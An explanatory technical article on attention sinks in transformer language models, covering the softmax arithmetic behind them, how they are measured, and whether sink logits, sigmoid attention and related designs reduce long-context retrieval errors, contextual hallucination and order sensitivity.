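# Attention variants that remove attention sinks, and whether they reduce in-context errors

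## What attention sinks are and which errors they are blamed for

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the input, that receives much of a language model's attention although its content is of little use. Sinks appear in nearly every standard transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress the mismatch between how much attention a sink gets and how little information it carries, so high attention alone does not make a token a sink. In text models, the sink is typically the marker that many of them place at the start of every input.

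Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways of computing attention that shrink or remove the sink. Some add a term to the softmax denominator or replace softmax with another function. Others multiply the attention output by a learned gate, or subtract one attention pattern from another. Some of the resulting models are also better at finding facts in long documents, sticking to a supplied text, or handling reordered examples. The sink may have caused the earlier errors, but the new designs also change other things, which makes it hard to tell what produced the improvement.

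### How a head divides its attention

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that move information between positions. A head turns each hidden state into three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at the current position, the key encodes what kind of information a token can provide, and the value is the content the head copies from that token.

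At position $t$ the head compares the current query with the key of every token so far, which gives a score $x_{t,s}$ for each token $s$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$x_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{x_{t,s}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{x_{t,j}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. At every position, the head's weights over all $s$ sum to exactly one whatever the scores are, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. The head therefore cannot lower its total attention weight, only change how it is distributed.

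This is a problem when none of the tokens are relevant to a head. Suppose a head copies information from names, and the text so far consists of four tokens, none of them a name. For simplicity, let each token's value be a single number, with 0.1 for the first token and 2, 6 and 4 for the others. If all four scores are 0, each token gets a weight of a quarter and the head outputs about 3. Lowering all four scores to −10 doesn't change the weights or the output, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. The model then mixes this output into the hidden state as noise.

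If the first token instead has a score of 5 and the others stay at 0, the first token takes 148/151 of the attention weight, or 98 per cent, since $e^5$ is about 148. Because its value is tiny, the output drops to about 0.18. If a name then appears as the fourth token with a score of 10, it takes over 99 per cent of the weight, and the head outputs 3.97, almost exactly the name's value of 4. A first token with a small value therefore lets the head abstain, or contribute almost nothing, when no token is relevant.

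Real heads work like this. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B that concentrates its attention on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. The start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Meta's Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are also short, which should lower its attention scores, but they point in much the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which raises the scores by more.

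### The discovery in streaming inference

The term "attention sink" came from work on a memory problem. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which keeps growing during a long conversation. The obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (1 would be perfect), was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead.

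The model needed tokens in the first four positions, but it made little difference to predictions tens of thousands of tokens later which tokens they were. When four line breaks replaced the book's original first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60.

Most later work repeats the explanation that Xiao and colleagues gave. Because the weights must sum to one, surplus attention has to land somewhere, and the first tokens are the ones that every later token can attend to, so training settles on them. Delete them from the cache and the largest term in the softmax denominator goes with them. In the example above, deleting the first token would raise the three irrelevant ones from under 1 per cent of the weight to a third each, and the output of an idle head from 0.18 to 4. With the sink tokens kept, models from several families ran stably over 4 million tokens. (That is stable prediction and not memory,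 since everything between the first four tokens and the recent window is gone.)

Barbero and colleagues point to papers from 2019 that had already described the pattern as "null attention" or a "no-op". The streaming work added evidence that trained models depend on it. One cannot simply delete the sink from a finished model, and most designs that remove it change the attention rule before training.

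For a typical size, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured an ordinary softmax model and found 46.7 per cent of attention on the first token, averaged across layers. In layer 21 it was 83 per cent. The model had 15 billion parameters, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

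### Three errors with text in the prompt

The errors at issue all concern text that the model has in front of it, as opposed to facts it picked up in training.

One error blamed on attention sinks is failure to retrieve a fact from a long input. In the usual test, the model must retrieve a "needle", a single fact placed at a chosen depth in a long stretch of filler. Strong models now pass the simple version almost every time, as Rizwan and colleagues note, so newer benchmarks such as RULER vary the number and type of needles. Models tend to find facts near the two ends of the input more easily than facts in the middle.

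A contextual hallucination is output that contradicts a text in the prompt or is not supported by it. For example, a summary of a contract dated 2021 might give the date as 2019, or include a penalty clause that is not in the contract. Repeating a false statement from the document is not a contextual hallucination.

Order sensitivity is a change in accuracy caused by rearranging the same examples in a prompt. People often teach a model a task by putting a few solved examples before the question, such as six film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". The order of the reviews carries no information about the task, so an ideal learner would do equally well with any order. But in a transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first review's representation therefore contains nothing from the other five, while the last one's may contain information from all of them, so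 reordering the reviews changes the calculation.

Attention sinks are blamed for in-context errors because weight on the first token reduces the weight available for relevant text, such as the needle in a retrieval test, a contract or the examples in a prompt. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) cites earlier papers for the claim that sinks can reduce the effective use of context and lower accuracy. Su and colleagues list hallucination and weak robustness among the problems that sinks make worse. Both papers make these claims while introducing the subject and cite other work for them, so the claims are only as strong as the experiments in that work. The link to order sensitivity is weaker, because it depends on assuming that misplaced attention somehow amplifies arbitrary effects of position.

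The budget argument is also weakened by the fact that a large average sink share doesn't show that working heads lack attention. In the example above, the head that put 98 per cent of its weight on the first token was idle, and the sink's share fell below 1 per cent as soon as the head had something to copy. An average of 46.7 per cent could come from a model whose working heads have too little attention left for other tokens, or from one in which many heads have nothing to do at most positions. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) switched off single heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Switching off the heads with the strongest sinks barely changed accuracy on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, which gives some support to the second explanation. But exam questions are short, and a head that is idle there might be active in a long document.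 Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that sinks are useful, because they keep a deep model from blending its tokens together.

### The sink is not the same as attention dilution

People complain of "wasted" attention in two quite different situations. The sink is one. The other is attention dilution, the fall in the relevant token's share of attention as more tokens compete with it. If the relevant token's score exceeds that of each of the other $n-1$ tokens by a margin $m$, its weight is

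$$a = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + n - 1}$$

Without a sink, a relevant token with a margin of 5 gets 60 per cent of the weight among 100 tokens and 1.5 per cent among 10,000. If one of the irrelevant tokens becomes a sink with the same score as the relevant one, these figures fall to 38 per cent and 1.4 per cent. The sink reduces the relevant token's share by more than a third in the short input but barely changes it in the long one, where the share is small mainly because there are so many ordinary tokens.

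Trained heads may not follow this arithmetic, because the margins can change with the input. A sink that holds half the attention budget halves the relevant token's share, whether the context is four thousand tokens or a million. Rizwan and colleagues reason that such a sink hurts more at a million tokens. They may be right in practice, since the same proportional loss may matter more once the share is already small. A design can fix one of these problems without fixing the other, and a better score on a long-context test does not by itself show which one improved.

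### How researchers measure sinks

The most direct measure is sink mass, the average share of attention weight that falls on the first token. For $L$ layers of $H$ heads each and an input of $T$ tokens, Rizwan and colleagues compute it as

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{L\,H\,(T-1)} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{t=2}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t,1}$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first can attend only to itself. Other groups are stricter. Ran-Milo and colleagues count only attention from the second half of the input, because early tokens have few alternatives to the first position. Sok and colleagues found that a very similar score falls as the input grows, most slowly in the heads with the strongest sinks, so two figures are comparable only at the same input length. An average can also hide a severe case, so it helps to report the worst layer too, such as the 83 per cent in the model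 that Qiu and colleagues measured.

Gu and colleagues instead measure the share of heads that put, on average, more than 0.3 of their weight on the first token. If every head puts 29 per cent there, sink mass is 29 per cent and the share of sink heads is zero. If half the heads put 31 per cent there and the rest put nothing, sink mass is 15.5 per cent and the share of sink heads is 50 per cent. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report a share of sink heads of 46.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained. This does not replicate the 46.7 per cent above, which is a sink mass.

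Both measures cover only the first token, but sinks also form at other tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) lists 829 secondary sink tokens in Qwen3-8B and 203,789 in Qwen3-32B, compared with 500 primary ones in each. Rizwan and colleagues therefore also measure the entropy of the attention weights, which is low whenever a head concentrates its attention, regardless of which tokens receive it.

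A less direct sign of a sink is a massive activation, a hidden-state coordinate whose value is hundreds or thousands of times the typical one. Massive activations usually occur on the same tokens as sinks, and Sun and colleagues worked out how they help produce sinks in standard models. An early layer writes enormous values into a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state. The next layer rescales that vector to a normal length before using it, which leaves the other coordinates close to zero. The first token's key is therefore almost the same in every text, so a head can learn to produce queries that match it.

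Even so, massive activations are a poor proxy for sinks, so a drop in activations does not establish that the sink has shrunk. When Sun and colleagues trained models with other ways of rescaling, one version reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the share of sink heads fell only from 46.0 to 42.0 per cent. In another version, the largest activation fell to 153 and the share of sink heads rose to 61.0 per cent.

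The last useful measure is the value norm, the length of the first token's value vector. The first token contributes its attention weight times its value vector to a head's output, so a large weight adds little if the vector is short. If the vector is long, the same weight means the head is copying something from the first token. Sink mass measures only the weight, so it can't distinguish these cases.

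### Why the measures do not carry over to new designs

All these measures assume softmax weights. They apply unchanged to a design with an output gate (a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 on a head's output), because it keeps those weights. They are harder to apply to other designs.

Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, independently of the other tokens. The weights don't add up to a fixed total, so the first token's weight isn't a share of the attention. Gu and colleagues convert it to a share by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights at that position. This is a reasonable substitute, but it can mislead. If a head's weights add up to 0.002 and half of that falls on the first token, the head counts as a strong sink even though it contributes almost nothing, which sigmoid attention was meant to allow.

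A sink logit is a learned number for each head whose exponential is added to the softmax denominator but which has no value vector. It takes up part of the attention budget, so sink mass on the real tokens can fall simply because the surplus attention has moved to the logit. Gu and colleagues tested a similar mechanism in small models of about 60 million parameters, adding an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18 per cent to zero, while 73 per cent of heads now had a sink on the extra slot. The models predicted text about as well as before. When they gave the slot a fixed non-zero value vector and progressively increased its length, the sink moved back to the first token. These models seem to have used the first token only because they lacked a better place to put attention without adding content. Sok and colleagues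 acknowledge the same limit for their own score, which would be uniformly low in a model with a constant in the denominator.

Differential attention subtracts a multiple of one softmax map from another, so its weights can be negative, and a small net weight can hide two large ones. If the first map puts 0.50 on the first token, the second puts 0.60 there and the multiplier is 0.8, the net weight is 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02. Measured by sink mass, this head has almost no sink, although each of its two maps has a large one. Gu and colleagues take absolute values for other attention rules with negative weights, which stops positive and negative weights from cancelling in an average. That would not reveal the two large weights here, because the head subtracts the maps before the absolute value is taken.

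### Two claims that must both hold

The claim that such a design reduces in-context errors by removing the sink has two parts. The first is that the design removes the sink, by a measure that is still meaningful for that design, and does not just provide a new slot for the same attention weight. The second is that removing the sink reduces the errors. Even if the first part is established, a better retrieval score than the standard softmax baseline does not establish the second, because something else in the design may have produced the gain. For example, Qiu and colleagues credit the output gate's benefits both to the non-linearity it adds between two otherwise linear steps and to its sparse, input-dependent suppression of head outputs. They attribute the loss of the sink to the sparsity, but the non-linearity would be present with or without a sink.

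## Adding a term to the softmax denominator

The smallest change that lets a head abstain is an extra term in the softmax denominator. Evan Miller proposed one in 2023, in a blog post titled "Attention Is Off by One". Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gives the reasoning: softmax attention cannot output nothing, and adding one to the denominator makes that possible. With softmax-plus-one, the weight of token $s$ at position $t$ becomes

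$$a'_{t,s} = \frac{e^{x_{t,s}}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{x_{t,j}}}$$

With the extra term in the denominator, the weights sum to less than one, and the sum shrinks as the scores fall. Suppose the head that copies information from names sees four tokens whose values are 0.1, 2, 6 and 4, none of them a name. Under ordinary softmax, its output is about 3 whether all four scores are 0 or −10. Under softmax-plus-one, the output is 2.4 when the scores are 0 and about 0.0005 when they are −10, so the head can output almost nothing without relying on a first token with a small value. If the fourth token is a name with a score of 10, the head still outputs almost exactly 4.

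### From a constant to a learned number

Adding exactly one gives every head the same threshold, although some heads have something to copy far more often than others. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models with downloadable weights, in which each head $h$ learns its own sink logit $b_h$:

$$a'_{t,s} = \frac{e^{x_{t,s}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{x_{t,j}}}$$

Since $e^0 = 1$, softmax-plus-one is the special case in which every $b_h$ stays at zero. Both formulas are equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose score is $b_h$ for every query and whose value is zero, so attention to it adds nothing to the output.

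The change adds one learned number per head, as MIT Han Lab points out. gpt-oss-20b has 64 heads in each of 24 layers, so these numbers make up 1,536 of its 20.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the term lets a head attend to none of the tokens, but its description of the architecture doesn't compare the models with one that lacks the term. It also describes a feature that matters below: every other layer lets a token attend only within a window of 128 tokens, while the layers in between cover the whole input, up to 131,072 tokens.

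### The extra term as a gate

The extra term has exactly the same effect as a gate on the head's output. Write $Z_t$ for the ordinary softmax denominator, $\sum_j e^{x_{t,j}}$, and $a_{t,s}$ for the ordinary softmax weight. Then

$$\frac{e^{x_{t,s}}}{Z_t + e^{b_h}} = \frac{e^{x_{t,s}}}{Z_t}\cdot\frac{Z_t}{Z_t + e^{b_h}} = a_{t,s}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b_h - \log Z_t}} = a_{t,s}\;\sigma(\log Z_t - b_h)$$

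Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\log Z_t$ is the logsumexp of the scores. The factor is the same for every token, so the head's output is its ordinary output multiplied by the gate $\sigma(\log Z_t - b_h)$. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. Fast attention software already computes the logsumexp, so they run ordinary attention and multiply its output by the gate afterwards.

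The gate depends on the input only through the logsumexp, a single number that summarises how well the current query matches all the keys. It therefore varies by position, and one strong match is enough to open it, whichever token that match comes from. The gate does not depend on the value vectors, so it opens for a well-matched token even when that token's content is useless.

The gate also leaves the ratios between tokens' attention weights unchanged. A needle that gets a tenth of the weight of the surrounding filler still gets a tenth whatever the sink logit is, so the added term doesn't reduce attention dilution among the real tokens. Consistent with this, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* that a length-dependent added term barely helped retrieval from very large collections, but scaling up the attention scores did help.

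### Why a fixed term fades in long inputs

Suppose nothing in the text is relevant, every token has a score of −2, and the sink logit is 0. With 8 tokens, $Z_t$ is $8e^{-2}$, or 1.08, and the weights sum to 1.08/2.08, about 0.52, so the head suppresses almost half of its output. With 1,000 tokens, $Z_t$ is 135 and the weights sum to 0.99, so the head suppresses almost none of its output, even though the text is no more relevant. The gate has the same value for 1,000 tokens with a score of −2 as for a single token with a score of 4.9, because the logsumexp is the same.

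For $n$ tokens that all have the score $s$, the weights sum to $\sigma(s + \log n - b_h)$. If the sink logit $b_h$ is 0, a head would have to lower its scores to −6.9 for 1,000 tokens and to −11.8 for 131,072 to keep this sum at 0.5. Heads might learn to do this, since queries can change with position, but the sink logit is the same for every input length.

The windowed layers in gpt-oss mostly avoid the problem because $n$ never exceeds 128 there. Wang found that the sink logits in gpt-oss-20b have layer averages from 1.1 to 4.1. The averages are higher in the full-attention layers, as one would expect if the sink logits partly compensate for longer inputs. They can't compensate fully, because going from 128 to 131,072 tokens at unchanged scores raises the logsumexp by 6.9, more than twice the difference between the smallest and largest averages. The heads in full-attention layers must therefore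 also lower their scores to abstain in very long inputs. Wang measured their attention only on inputs of 1,024 tokens, so how much they still abstain at 100,000 tokens is unknown.

### Whether the first-token sink goes away

It does in small models trained for the comparison. Wang trained these models on the same data in the same order, changing only the attention rule, and then ran similar measurements on gpt-oss-20b.

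| Model | Attention on the sink logit | First token's share of the remaining attention | Length of the first token's value vector, relative to later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, ordinary softmax | none | 11.1% | 0.36 |
| 350 million parameters, sink logit | 53.0% | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, windowed layers | 48% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b, full-attention layers | 34% | 6.4% | 1.31 |

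In the small models, the sink logit took far more attention than the first token had in the baseline, probably partly because the baseline spread its surplus attention over many tokens. The baseline put 46 per cent of its attention on the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors, compared with 13 per cent in the model with a sink logit. Measuring only the attention on the first token would have missed most of this difference. The small models also had a weaker first-token sink to begin with than the larger model Qiu and colleagues measured, where the first token took 46.7 per cent of attention.

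Findings on gpt-oss appear to conflict. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, still find first-token sinks in the model, particularly in the middle layers, and the strength of these sinks fluctuates from layer to layer. Wang concludes that gpt-oss behaves like the small models with a sink logit and does not need its own sink.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count sink heads, using the same threshold of 0.3 as Gu and colleagues, while Wang averages over heads. The layers Wang measured could still include sink heads, since in six of the twelve full-attention layers the first token received between 9 and 17 per cent of the attention on real tokens. A layer would reach 17 per cent if a third of its heads put half their attention on the first token and the others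 put none there.

The jumps between layers also fit Wang's figures. In a windowed layer, only the first 128 of 1,024 positions can attend to the first token, so its average share of attention could not exceed 12.5 per cent even if every head at those positions put all its attention there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also suggest that the limited window causes the alternation.

Researchers still disagree about why heads attend to the first token. In the six layers where Wang found the most attention on it, the first token's value vector was 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as a typical one. A head that only needed to discard surplus attention would do better to put it on a token with a short value vector, which adds less to the output, so Wang treats the first token as content that the head reads. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may still use the first token and its massive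 activations to add a constant to a head's output, because a sink logit has no value vector and can't be used for this. Their hypothesis would also explain the long value vectors.

The two readings are compatible. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector can't contain information about the rest of the text, and it is natural to guess that the vector is roughly constant across texts. Comparing the vector across texts would test this, but Wang reports only its length. On present evidence, gpt-oss-20b mostly no longer uses the first token to absorb unneeded attention, but some of its heads still use it for something else.

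Other models with a sink logit have kept more of the first-token sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax tried a sink logit in a pilot model of 10 billion parameters. The sink logit absorbed a good deal of attention in some heads, but the first token remained a sink in several others, especially those where the sink logit received little attention. MiniMax left the sink logit out of its final recipe because it added complexity and did not consistently improve perplexity on four sets of agent tasks. Fu and colleagues mention that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, another model with a sink logit.

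Lai and colleagues don't give the length of the first token's value vectors, so these sinks could be true dumps for surplus attention or more cases like gpt-oss. Their pilot model also belongs to a family in which each token attends only to selected blocks of the input. Still, there is no reason to expect a sink logit to rule out a first-token sink. A head that puts its surplus attention on a first token with a tiny value vector produces nearly the same output as one that uses the sink logit, so the training loss is nearly the same for both.

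### An extra token with a value of its own

A related design places an extra token with a learned key and value at the start of every input. Because the token has a value, the attention it absorbs still adds something to the output. If a head puts 98 per cent of its weight on an extra token with a value of 1.5, the token contributes 1.47, whereas the same weight on a sink logit contributes zero. Training can shrink the token's value, as it does for the first token in ordinary models, but a sink logit contributes zero even before training. In Wang's smallest models, softmax-plus-one and the sink logit gave a clear gain in training, but the extra token did not.

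However, a sink logit has no value vector, which may be a drawback. If Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues are right that gpt-oss takes a constant from its first token, a sink logit can't supply that constant, but an extra token with a learned value could.

Wang also tested whether a sink logit protects a model from noise. In each head of the trained models, Wang took the shortest quarter of the value vectors and added a noise vector to each. The noise vector was 0.4 times as long as the head's median value vector and pointed in the direction of a value vector from elsewhere, nearly always another text. At 350 million parameters, the loss (the average error in predicting the next token, about 3.0 without noise) rose by 0.119 in the baseline and by 0.015 in the model with a sink logit. The model with a sink logit was hurt less because it already gave the corrupted vectors less attention, not because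 the sink logit filtered out the noise. With noise four times as strong, most of the protection disappeared, and the loss rose by 5.9 in the baseline and by 5.0 in the model with a sink logit.

This is fairly direct evidence that abstention reduces how much irrelevant material a head lets through. But part of the baseline's damage may have come through the sink, because the noise is likely to affect a first token with a short value vector. Corrupted vectors are also very different from a misleading paragraph in a prompt.

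### First-token sinks as gates, and idle heads

Fu and colleagues apply the algebra of the sink logit to ordinary softmax as well. If the first token's value is close to zero, a head's output is approximately

$$o_t \approx (1 - a_{t,1}) \sum_{s=2}^{t} \tilde a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where $\tilde a_{t,s}$ are the softmax weights over the other tokens alone. A head with 98 per cent of its weight on the first token has in effect a gate set to 0.02. On this account, a model with a first-token sink already has a gate, and a sink logit gives it a cleaner one.

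The identity is exact for a sink logit but only approximate for the first token, and a check by Fu and colleagues shows that the approximation can fail. They set the first token's value vector to zero in every head of two trained models. The average over nine benchmarks fell from 66.9 to 65.9 in Qwen3-14B and from 70.4 to 64.1 in Qwen3-8B. They call the loss negligible, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-8B, whose MMLU score dropped from 75.4 to 50.3. When they did this only in heads where the first token received more than 75 per cent of the attention, the averages did not fall. Strong sinks therefore seem to work as gates, but in heads with weaker sinks the first token's value evidently matters, as it may in gpt-oss.

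A first-token sink already works as a gate, but Fu and colleagues argue that it restricts the geometry of attention, which would be a reason to use a separate sink logit instead. In their account, queries have to stay close to the first token's key and the keys of other tokens have to stay away from it, which leaves less room to tell those other tokens apart. In their two-dimensional plots, queries and keys form two opposed clusters in ordinary models and spread out more in models with a sink logit or an output gate. But the plots compare finished models from different developers, which differ in much besides the attention rule. A sink logit also imposes a constraint, since a head can abstain only if its query scores low against every key.

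Fu and colleagues also use the gate values to measure how much each head is used. In Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which has output gates, a few heads have a high average gate value and many have an average near zero. They call this head collapse, by analogy with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks and training can end up favouring the same few. A low average doesn't prove that a head is wasted, since it may do a rare job well. But the pattern in gpt-oss shows that a sink logit does not by itself make idle heads active. This weakens the idea that attention taken away from the first token becomes available for relevant text.

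Fu and colleagues then trained models with an added penalty for using heads unevenly. The scores are averages over ten general benchmarks.

| Parameters | Ordinary softmax | Ordinary softmax with penalty | Sink logit | Sink logit with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 41.1 |
| 1 billion | 42.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| 2 billion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.5 |

The sink logit alone added 0.7 to 0.9 points. The penalty alone added slightly more at every size, and at 2 billion parameters ordinary softmax with the penalty had the highest score of the four configurations. The differences are small, and each configuration has only one score.

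The penalty also helped when Fu and colleagues fine-tuned existing softmax models. On six question-answering tasks with long documents, Qwen3-8B scored 55.4 with the penalty and 50.7 without it, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.0 with it and 40.5 without it. The penalty acts on how much attention heads give the first token, so these results do not rule out the sink as a cause of errors. They do show that a model can get better at using long documents while keeping ordinary softmax, with no other place to put surplus attention.

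## Sigmoid attention and other rules whose weights need not sum to one

A sink logit lets a head's total attention fall below one, but the tokens still compete. They share a denominator, so a higher score for one token lowers the weight of every other. Sigmoid attention does away with the shared denominator. The weight of token $s$ at position $t$ is

$$a_{t,s} = \sigma(x_{t,s} + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_{t,s}+b)}}, \qquad b = -\log n$$

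where $n$ is the length of the input. The bias comes from Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, a study by researchers at Apple. With this bias, the weight simplifies to $e^{x_{t,s}}/(e^{x_{t,s}} + n)$, which is what softmax with a sink logit of $\log n$ would give the token if it were the only one in the text. No other token's score appears in the formula.

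If a head sees 8 tokens and all the scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 1/9 and the total is 0.89, close to the softmax total of 1. If all the scores are −4, each weight is about 0.0023 and the total is 0.02. As with softmax-plus-one, the head can bring its output close to zero just by giving every token a low score.

If one token's score then rises to 4, its weight becomes 0.87 and the other seven weights don't change. A second token with a score of 4 would also get 0.87, so those two weights alone would add up to about 1.75. Because the weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, a large weight on the first token doesn't reduce the weight on a needle elsewhere in the text, although the first token's value vector still adds to the output.

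The bias matters most at the start of training, when scores are near zero. Without it, each token would get a weight of 0.5, and a head attending to 4,096 tokens would add up half of every value vector, whereas softmax would average the vectors. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore chose a bias that gives a score of zero a weight of about $1/n$, as softmax would. In their language models, $n$ is the training length at every position. A token with only ten tokens to attend to therefore starts with a total weight of about 0.002, and the head has to learn higher scores to copy anything that early in the text.

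### Which part of softmax produces the sink

Softmax exponentiates the scores and then divides by their sum. To study the two steps separately, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters that differed only in the attention rule. They used no length bias.

| Rule | Do the weights have to sum to one? | Share of sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
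| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one (exponential below zero, a straight line above) | no | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| Product of two small networks' outputs, partly normalised | no, and they can be negative | 0.2% | 3.85 |

The two sigmoid rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the weights are divided by their sum. The sink is stronger than under softmax with this division and almost gone without it, so the exponential evidently does not produce the sink.

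For the unnormalised models, Gu and colleagues had to convert the weights into shares of their total, which can overstate the sink in a head whose weights are all close to zero. That error would only raise the figures, so it can't explain the near-zero results.

They conclude that sinks depend on weights that are both non-negative and forced to sum to one. The last row doesn't quite establish that non-negativity matters. That model's denominator is the larger of 1 and the absolute value of the sum, so the weights can be negative but can also add up to less than one. Either change could have removed the sink.

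The result held at 1 billion parameters. The share of sink heads fell from 45.1 per cent with softmax to 2.5 per cent with unnormalised sigmoid attention, and the massive activations disappeared too. The loss was slightly higher with sigmoid attention, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

A second group, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), found the same pattern on a toy problem in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens followed by a pair that the model could predict from the context. Heads that help predict the pair are not needed at the random positions. At those positions, consistently more heads put over 90 per cent of their weight on the first token when the attention rule had positive, normalised weights.

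Varre and colleagues also ask why a single token ends up with the surplus. A head could abstain just as well by spreading its weight over many tokens with short value vectors. Their answer is about training. In a simplified model where the scores and values are free to change, let $s_i$ be the softmax weight of token $i$, $x_i$ its score, and $u_i$ the extent to which its value vector pushes the output in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent in very small steps then gives

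$$\frac{du_i}{dt} \propto s_i, \qquad \frac{dx_i}{dt} \propto s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j s_j u_j\Big)$$

Training with softmax attention raises a token's score when its value is more useful than the weighted average. The higher score gives the token more weight, which makes its value improve faster. The paper proves that with a yes-or-no classification loss, all the weight ends up on one token. With squared error, the gradients die out sooner and the weight concentrates only partially. The score updates in sigmoid attention don't subtract an average, and sigmoid attention showed no such runaway effect in the paper's simulations. On this account, a sink can form even if the task gives the model no reason to prefer it to a more even spread of weight.

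Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, start from a different property of the first token, that it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a single value vector, while later tokens' outputs are averages of many. Averaging reduces variation, so the first token's output is an outlier, which later parts of the network amplify into a massive activation. To test this, they blocked the eleventh token in Llama-2-7B from attending to any earlier token, and it became a sink.

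They then trained 152-million-parameter models that kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. This greatly reduced the sink, even though the attention weights still summed to one. Validation loss averaged 2.742 over four runs, compared with 2.781 for the baseline.

The result is still compatible with the abstention account. If a later step rescales every head's output to the same size, a head can no longer make its contribution small by putting its weight on a short value vector, so it has little to gain from a sink. But the experiment does challenge the idea that heads badly need to be able to contribute almost nothing, since these heads mostly couldn't and the model predicted text better. It is unknown whether that holds in larger models.

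### What it takes to match softmax

Ramapuram and colleagues trained matched pairs of language models with softmax and sigmoid attention. The scores are averages over a set of English benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training length | Extra normalisation of the attention output | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | no | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | no | 49.2 | 48.2 |
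| 1 billion | 4,096 | yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

Doubling the training length put sigmoid attention a point behind softmax, a gap that Ramapuram and colleagues attribute to slight instabilities in training. Adding an extra normalisation layer after the attention step, which they call "hybrid-norm", removed this deficit. They added the layer to the softmax models too, so the last two rows are fair comparisons. Sigmoid leads in those rows by less than a point, which is too small to count as an improvement, but the results show that a model of 7 billion parameters can do without normalised weights.

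Other stabilisers depend on the task. All the language models in the table use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, which keeps the initial weights small. In speech recognition, training was unstable without normalised queries and keys. Speech and image models also needed LayerScale, a learned multiplier on each layer's output that starts close to zero. Normalising queries and keys also made softmax language models less sensitive to the learning rate, so not all of these effects are specific to sigmoid attention.

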